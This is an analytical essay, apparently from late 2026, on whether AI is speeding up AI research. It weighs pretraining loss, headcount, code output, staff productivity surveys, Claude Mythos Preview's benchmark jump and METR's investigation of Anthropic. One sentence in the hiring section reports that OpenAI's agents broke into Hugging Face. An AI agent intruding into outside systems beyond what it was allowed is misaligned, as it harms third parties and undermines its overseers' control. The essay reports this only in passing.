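Kaplan's reply concentrates on the stage after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while leaving its pretraining loss unchanged, which Pachocki had also conceded about models trained to reason at length. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. To demonstrate them, Kaplan set the loss of several models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report these figures:

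| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 140 |

The three OpenAI models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points on AECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

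The AECI figures aren't perfectly comparable because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out, Anthropic obtained them with different test settings. As a partial check, Epoch AI's public index puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, a gap of 4.4 points compared with 6.5 on AECI. Both indices rank o3 higher, and different test settings are unlikely to account for all of a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and o3.

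Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A company with a very low-loss base model can probably turn it into a capable product, so a published drop in loss should make forecasters expect better models. They can't infer from a flat loss that progress has stopped.

According to Radar Digital, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, but that measures of capability had not accelerated to match. One possible explanation is that a company may need months to get the full benefit of a better base model.

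Another possible explanation is that the earlier progress was faster than it looked. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI switched tokenizers after GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced longer tokens, the switch would have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the improvement. The speed-up in 2026 would then look larger than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, and acknowledges that it held out only a small amount.

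Anthropic's curve can't settle the question, because it uses different text and units. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. The lowest point on Anthropic's curve is also a model that Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released, so outsiders can't test its capabilities.

If companies adopted a limit on loss, forecasters would also learn less from loss. Kaplan expects developers would game the measure or put more effort into reinforcement learning to get around the limit. A company could then keep its loss just above the limit for a year while its models improved as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3.

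## Hiring, headcount and staff reports of productivity

If AI tools are speeding up AI research, researchers should be among the first to notice. Forecasters therefore watch how many people AI companies employ, how much code those employees produce, and how much more productive the employees think AI makes them. Hiring is the easiest of these to see from outside, but people draw opposite conclusions from it.

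Some treat continued hiring as proof that automation is far away:

1. A company whose AI could soon do its engineers' work would stop hiring engineers.
2. The company is still hiring engineers.
3. So it isn't close to automating them.

Others argue from a slowdown:

1. The company is hiring fewer people than before.
2. A company needs fewer new people when AI does more of the work.
3. So AI must be doing more of the work.

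AI can complement labour as well as substitute for it. Both arguments cover only substitution, where each task AI takes over leaves less for people to do. When AI is a complement, it makes each worker more valuable. An engineer who directs several AI agents gets more done than one who types every line, which gives the company a reason to hire more engineers.

If AI takes over half the work in every project, a company that runs the same number of projects needs half as many engineers. But projects also become cheaper, so the company might run four times as many and need twice its original number of engineers. In general, if AI does a fraction p of the work and total work grows by a factor of Q, the company needs Q × (1 − p) times as many engineers. Staff numbers rise if total work more than doubles when AI does half of it, but total work has to grow more than tenfold when AI does 90%. Hiring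 can therefore rise through most of automation and collapse only near the end, which is one reason to treat it as a late indicator.

A company may also keep hiring engineers while expecting to automate their work soon. If it expects to automate engineering in 18 months and a new engineer takes three months to become useful, it still gets 15 months of work from each person it hires now. It may also hire engineers to build the automation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

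### What Anthropic's headcount shows

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes both figures from the company's registration statement. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) put the number at 3,000 in early December 2025.

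These three numbers are consistent with either interpretation. Anthropic's workforce more than tripled in the eleven months to December 2025 and grew by about 77% in the next ten, so percentage growth slowed sharply. But the company added about 190 people a month in the first period and about 230 in the second, so hiring sped up in absolute terms. The 3,000 is a round number, and a modest error in it could reverse the comparison of monthly hiring.

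AI companies also grew this fast when their models could do little engineering. In 2023, The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that Anthropic is close to automating engineering at 20%, and the chance of rapid headcount growth at 60% if it is and 70% if it isn't. Seeing the growth should lower the first estimate only to about 18%.

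Sales growth is an obvious alternative explanation for hiring. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Large customers create a need for salespeople, support staff and lawyers, regardless of how AI affects the company's research.

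Revenue per employee does not solve this problem, because it rises whenever sales grow faster than staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. But a company that sells access to software can serve many more customers without hiring in proportion, so the increase would probably have been large even if Claude had done none of Anthropic's own work.

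Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it can afford nearly any number of engineers. A future hiring freeze there would therefore be more informative than one at a company short of cash.

Competition for talent can increase hiring because companies may recruit scarce researchers partly to keep them from competitors. It can also increase job advertisements without increasing headcount. IBTimes UK reports that selected shareholders, including current and former Anthropic employees, could sell about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026. If newly rich employees leave, the company has to advertise for replacements, which will look like rapid growth to an outsider who counts advertisements.

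New products need new teams, and security work can expand suddenly after an incident. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's work to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such work can keep engineers busy even while AI writes most of the ordinary code.

### Which hires would be informative

Total headcount includes both the few hundred or few thousand people who do AI research and people whose work has little to do with it. A breakdown by role would help, but there is little public evidence of that kind. Forecasters can't tell from Anthropic's total how many of its staff are researchers, and comparable recent figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to find. Job advertisements list roles, but one advertisement may fill twenty posts or none.

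| Role | Ordinary reasons to hire | Change that would favour automation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Competition for talent; more chips to run experiments on | The company stops replacing junior researchers who leave, while the number of experiments keeps rising |
| Engineers | New products; more customers | Engineering staff shrink while sales staff and research spending keep growing |
| Sales and support | Growth in revenue | Hardly any, since automated customer support reveals little about research |
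| Safety and security | Incidents; new laws; commitments to outside evaluators | Many engineers move from writing code to supervising agents |

A fall in engineering staff is stronger evidence that engineering is close to automation when other parts of the company are growing, because weak sales or a shortage of money would normally reduce hiring everywhere. Suppose a fall in engineering staff has a probability of 0.3 if engineering is close to automation and 0.1 if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The probabilities of seeing the same fall together with rising sales staff and research spending might be 0.2 and 0.02, for a ratio of 10.

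Junior hiring will probably change first. Todd reports an Anthropic survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Nobody thought this was possible with Claude Opus 4.6. A company might still keep hiring juniors because it wants senior people later.

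Some of the best data is private. When METR investigated Anthropic, it saw headcount figures, records linking progress to particular employees, and code counts for some research teams, according to the report, which thezvi quotes.

### More code is not equally more research

Code is easier to count than research, and AI companies publish figures for it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

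Even if all the code were equally good, research would speed up by less than eight times. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, while the other half (reading, planning, interpreting results) takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law output rises to only about 1.8 times its previous level.

In that calculation, however, the amount of code also rises only 1.8 times, because each project needs the same amount as before. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Either they found ways to use extra code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used this observation to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a worker's useful output. Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics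 for output that needs two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with code. If the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula makes a particular assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when replacement is easier. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else. Kwa calculated the uplift for several values of σ, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

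| σ | How much faster coding must be to explain eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When code output has risen about eightfold, the uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers will produce that much more of it only if coding has become far faster, which also frees up time for the rest of the job. If it can, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in coding speed and in time spent coding almost cancel when output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is why the title mentions that number.

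They cancel much less well for later figures. By the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and in September Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase, according to Mint. Putting 45 into Kwa's model gives an uplift of 3.7 when σ is 0.5, 6.7 when it is 1 and 12.2 when it is 2. Anthropic may have counted slightly different things in the two quarters. But research very probably didn't become five times faster in three months, so the later figure looks more like evidence that the amount of code engineers contribute no longer tracks the pace of research.

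The estimate is also sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the eightfold figure implies an uplift of 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if it is 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the middle of what colleagues thought reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

Kwa's own doubts are mostly about whether new code is equivalent to old code:

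- **AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code.** With this change to the model, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- **AI may use more lines to do the same thing.** In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. The central estimate was 1.83 times as many, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Combined with the previous adjustment, this brings the uplift down to about 2.
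- **People may write code that they would never have bothered with before.** Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.
- **Researchers may spend too long on code because using AI is fun.** The model assumes that they use their time well.

Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is probable, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher, but objects to changing one's mind so much because of one metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very low value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. With β at 0.5, that gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

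Rush's objection seems right about the size of the update. In the model, the ease of replacing other work with code hardly matters at a factor of eight, so the answer depends on how much of the code is useful. Anthropic could estimate that by comparing what samples of old and new code do. It could also report the figures for research teams alone, since an increase among product teams would do little for research.

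### Other measures of AI's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and taken part in more than 90% of it, Infobae reports. Anthropic's estimate of the share Claude led in February was below 1%. The company's own models produced the ratings behind these numbers, so an error in how they classify who "led" a task could affect all the estimates.

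The share of work Claude does is only a rough guide to how much it speeds people up. If Claude did 26% of the work without using any human time and gave no help with the rest, people would finish everything 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also assists with most of the remaining work, or lower because people have to check what it does. The rise in Claude's share since February is more informative than its level because it suggests that researchers now trust Claude with whole tasks.

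OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. This measures effort, so hours that agents spend on failed tasks also count. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics.

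A more modest observation in the same post may be better evidence. Researchers asked for less technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because so few people came. The researchers weren't doing this to impress investors. The change shows that agents had removed one bottleneck, but not how much that bottleneck had slowed research.

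Epoch AI studied OpenAI's engineers through the public code of Codex, the company's coding agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each contribution from 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of the days when someone contributed, the estimate exceeded 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

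### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Asking staff how much more they get done with AI would avoid many of these problems, but people are bad at judging this. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly assigned which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers would do with AI and which without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up instead of slowing them down, though METR no longer trusts this type of trial to measure the size of the speed-up. In the follow-up study, 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. Many developers also run several agents at once,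 which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

The gap between perceived and measured productivity is still relevant, but forecasters can't correct for it by a fixed amount. The developers in 2025 overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and nobody knows whether people who have used agents every day for a year make a larger or smaller error.

Staff reports of productivity are ambiguous partly because "more productive" can mean working faster or producing more valuable work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work was with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

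METR gives an example of how AI can increase a worker's speed much more than the value of their work. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website, which would otherwise have taken 30 times as long, and does everything else at the usual speed. Measured by speed, the academic is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as productive. But the academic wouldn't have built the website without AI, and it barely improves the research. Tasks that people wouldn't do without AI are common. In an Anthropic study of 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*.

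Even the answers about value may be unreliable. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

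Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about that risk, because the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, based on other evidence.

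Later polls gave much higher numbers. Todd reports that in February, Anthropic's researchers put their median productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at 2 times, and that the geometric mean for Mythos Preview was 4 times. In October, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The October figure came partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to an equal acceleration of the company.

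The trend in these answers may be more reliable than their level. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, a rise from 4 to 12 still means the true gain tripled. But the polls asked different groups, and some reported medians while others reported averages, and a few very high answers can raise an average. People may also be using AI for more tasks like the academic's website, which would increase reported speed without increasing value as much.

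METR advises companies to ask about value, define it carefully, survey more people, and put the question to managers or staff who study productivity. It would also like some volunteers to go without AI for a month, so that they could compare working with and without it instead of imagining how they would manage.

### Why individual uplift exceeds faster progress

Even if staff estimate their own productivity gains correctly, AI progress would speed up by much less, because research also needs computing power. A researcher who thinks of experiments four times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them on. The speedup is also smaller because some staff don't work on research, and some of the usual improvement in models comes from using more compute.

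Todd thought Anthropic's fourfold figure was too high, partly because of METR's 2025 trial, and preferred Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives the same figure for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

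Greenblatt has suggested a formula for this kind of conversion, which Kwa quotes:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa can therefore claim an uplift above 2 without contradicting Anthropic, which said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Todd's conversion from 1.6 to 1.2 implies a smaller speedup for the same uplift. It corresponds to an exponent of about 0.39 on labour, so doubling the pace would take an uplift of about six.

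| Estimate of uplift | Speed of progress, exponent 0.39 | Speed of progress, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt, early 2026) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.83 (Kwa, July 2026) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Anthropic estimated that a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of progress, which fits the lower exponent better. Neither exponent is well established, and both conversions leave out research that AI does by itself, which would speed up the company without making anyone more productive.

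The table allows a rough check on the October poll. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while a real twelvefold uplift should have made progress between 2.6 and 3.9 times as fast. The staff were probably exaggerating, although models finished by October reflect work done months earlier, when uplift was lower. But the people who discounted such reports most heavily were also wrong. As thezvi points out, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

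## One jump followed through: Claude Mythos Preview and the question of acceleration in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a test case for these methods, because forecasters wrote down rival explanations for its scores within weeks and METR later examined Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and at first did not release it to the public. Outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own figures.

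### The jump and its possible causes

Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on AECI, the company's own capability index. That trend rose by roughly 15.6 points a year, so the model arrived about four and a half months earlier than the trend implied. METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

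The apparent acceleration depended on where the analyst put the bend in the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic tried two places in its system card. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times the old rate. The essay takes its title from the higher figure, because two months at 4.28 times the old rate equal 8.6 months at the old rate. But that slope depends almost entirely on two models announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been a third lower.

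Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Its staff interviewed the people responsible, who reported no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest for it to support in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive research information. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

This account calls for some caution, because researchers may underrate the help they got with their own discoveries, and because Anthropic's safety policy commits it to stronger precautions once AI dramatically accelerates its research, which could give it a reason to understate the effect. The timing still supports the company's account. Its researchers had estimated a median productivity gain of 2 times from Opus 4.6, and even if that estimate was accurate, the conversions used earlier imply that overall progress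 would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

Todd set out four explanations soon after the announcement. The first was chance, or Anthropic catching up with competitors. A single data point hardly moves a trend line, and Anthropic's models had lagged on Epoch AI's index. The second was an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large.

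He also considered whether AI might be learning general agentic skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors. A model that has learned these well enough for tasks lasting weeks might soon manage tasks lasting months, so scores on agentic benchmarks would grow faster and faster. One reader doubted this, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years.

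The remaining possibility was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was progressing three times as fast. Todd thought this unlikely because he estimated the speed-up from AI at about 1.2 times. He thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up and a large training run, but he ruled nothing out.

More than one of these explanations can be true, since a company can do an unusually large training run in the same months that its researchers get better tools. Later models should have fallen back towards the old line if either of Todd's favourites was right, but kept up the rapid pace if the cause was general agentic skill or faster research. To tell those last two apart, a forecaster would want to know whether other companies were speeding up as well. General agentic skill should help any company that trains agents, whereas an advantage in AI-assisted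 research might stay inside one company for a while.

### What the indicators showed

Todd named five things to watch over the following three months: Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% reliability, whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, Anthropic's revenue growth, better estimates of uplift, and the price of compute.

He expected the 80% horizon to be about six hours if the AECI score was a fair guide. METR's headline figure was for the 50% horizon, which was about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If horizons had kept doubling every 89 to 131 days, the two rates in METR's revised data, a model announced two months later should have reached 17 to 19 hours. Todd's conversion from AECI implied about 40 hours. METR's interval contains all of these values, so the figure couldn't show which explanation was right. Mythos Preview was near the limit of what the tasks could measure,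 which is why Anthropic kept the words "at least" when it repeated the 16-hour figure in *When AI builds itself*.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, came nine days later and was on the trend from before Mythos Preview. This supports Todd's favoured explanations less than it appears to. According to leaked information quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus tier, so an Opus model could be on the old Opus trend even if Anthropic's research had sped up. Nine days also left little time for Mythos Preview to help build Opus 4.7, although staff had probably used it before the announcement.

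In the worked example at the start, a follow-up model on the old trend cut the probability of a lasting speed-up from 0.20 to 0.08. The example assumed only a 0.30 chance of such a result if the speed-up was real. For Opus 4.7, 0.60 seems fairer, and the probability then falls only to 0.15.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because companies can't easily game it. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even if no company's growth does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. OpenAI was growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If OpenAI grows 3.5 times and Anthropic 10 times, their combined revenue grows 4.8 times in a year when Anthropic starts with a fifth of the total, and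 6.75 times when it starts with half.

Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic would keep up its own pace of growth after overtaking OpenAI. At first it grew much faster. Revenue figures in its share prospectus imply that sales in the first half of 2026 were nearly five times those of the previous six months, an annualised rate of more than 20 times. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, according to Fortune. Neither change is much use for judging research. Todd had already predicted that the first quarter's annualised rate of 81 times couldn't last because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers, and a chip shortage would slow sales even if research was accelerating.

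The argument from compute prices starts with the value of the work a chip can do. Todd estimated that an H100, a widely used GPU, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's abilities. An American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so if AI could fully replace one, companies would bid chip prices much higher. Rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in the four months before Todd wrote, they rose by 30%. That put them about 46% above where they would have been if the usual decline had continued.

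As Todd acknowledged, the popularity of AI coding tools could explain this rise by itself, so the rise is nearly as probable without faster research as with it. Later prices are also hard to compare. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX works out at $3.90 to $7.80 per GPU-hour, depending on how many chips it covers, but it may involve other kinds of chip and reserves capacity for years.

Estimates of uplift improved but didn't converge. In July, Kwa (2026) concluded from Anthropic's code output that uplift was probably above 2, though some of his colleagues disagreed. The debate had also focused too much on whether AI could replace a researcher. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

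By the end of Todd's three months, none of the five indicators had settled the question, and the most informative evidence was on Anthropic's own computers.

### METR's investigation

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews. According to the description Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training efficiency, the company's spending on its own AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results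 for them.

METR could also solve a problem with outside estimates, which is that companies choose when to announce their models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that, for models Anthropic never released, one of the most useful dates was the day most employees got access. Using that date puts a model on the timeline when it starts to be useful inside the company.

The three newest unreleased models mattered most, because the explanations had implied nearly the same scores in April but quite different ones by autumn. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put Mythos Preview at 161. From there, a comparable model six months later should score about 163 if progress had returned to the old line, 169 if it had kept the gain and continued at the old pace, and 176 if it was growing at 1.9 times the old pace. The unreleased models' scores were evidence against the second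 case, in which progress kept the gain and continued at the old pace.

METR's main estimate for growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising towards that figure. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models. These estimates share most of their data points, so they are not independent confirmations.

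| Estimate of growth on AECI | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Mythos Preview system card, bend at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

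The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising, and not everyone on the team agreed.

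The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is the most awkward result, and METR offers two readings of it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the later rise only corrects that error and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores the better guide to real capability. Forecasters outside the company can't easily tell which reading is right. Those interested in AI as a whole should probably give the 1.4 considerable weight, since an acceleration at one company can partly reflect that company's history.

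METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look impressive, and because AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. It could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The strongest models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which makes differences between them harder to measure.

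### How much of the speed-up came from AI

After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

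The share was probably much smaller when the acceleration began. METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is then easier to reconcile with METR's findings, because human research could have produced most of that model's gains and AI could have sustained the faster pace afterwards.

People inside Anthropic also disagreed about the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying many more ideas now that AI had removed the day or two each used to take to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Hiring is a weak explanation for a lasting change of pace, because Anthropic's headcount grew by a smaller percentage in 2026 than in 2025, though these figures count all staff, not just researchers.

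Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to how productive the researchers would have to be to achieve it. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

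Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, and assumes that researchers' labour and chips for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms. Labour would then have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the necessary uplift might be about 10 after several months. Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. Under a simpler conversion that ignores the growing difficulty, the staff seem to have exaggerated. The agreement between the two figures doesn't settle the matter, because the poll was too informal and Cotra's result depends too much on its assumptions.

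METR's finding does count against Anthropic's April estimate that doubling the pace of progress through this route would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what the company had observed. Greenblatt thought that an uplift of 4 would already make progress 1.75 times as fast. METR's finding is consistent with an answer between these two estimates, unless Anthropic's researchers are far more productive than even they report.

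### Evidence that the public can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its conclusions, but not the redacted material itself.

In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress.

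Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. This is plausible because a company has more reason to hide a method that works than one that doesn't. But METR described much of the hidden evidence as ambiguous, and wrote that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The hidden evidence may have persuaded most of the team without being decisive.

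Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

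METR's conclusions differed from those Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and criticised the public report for understating the acceleration.

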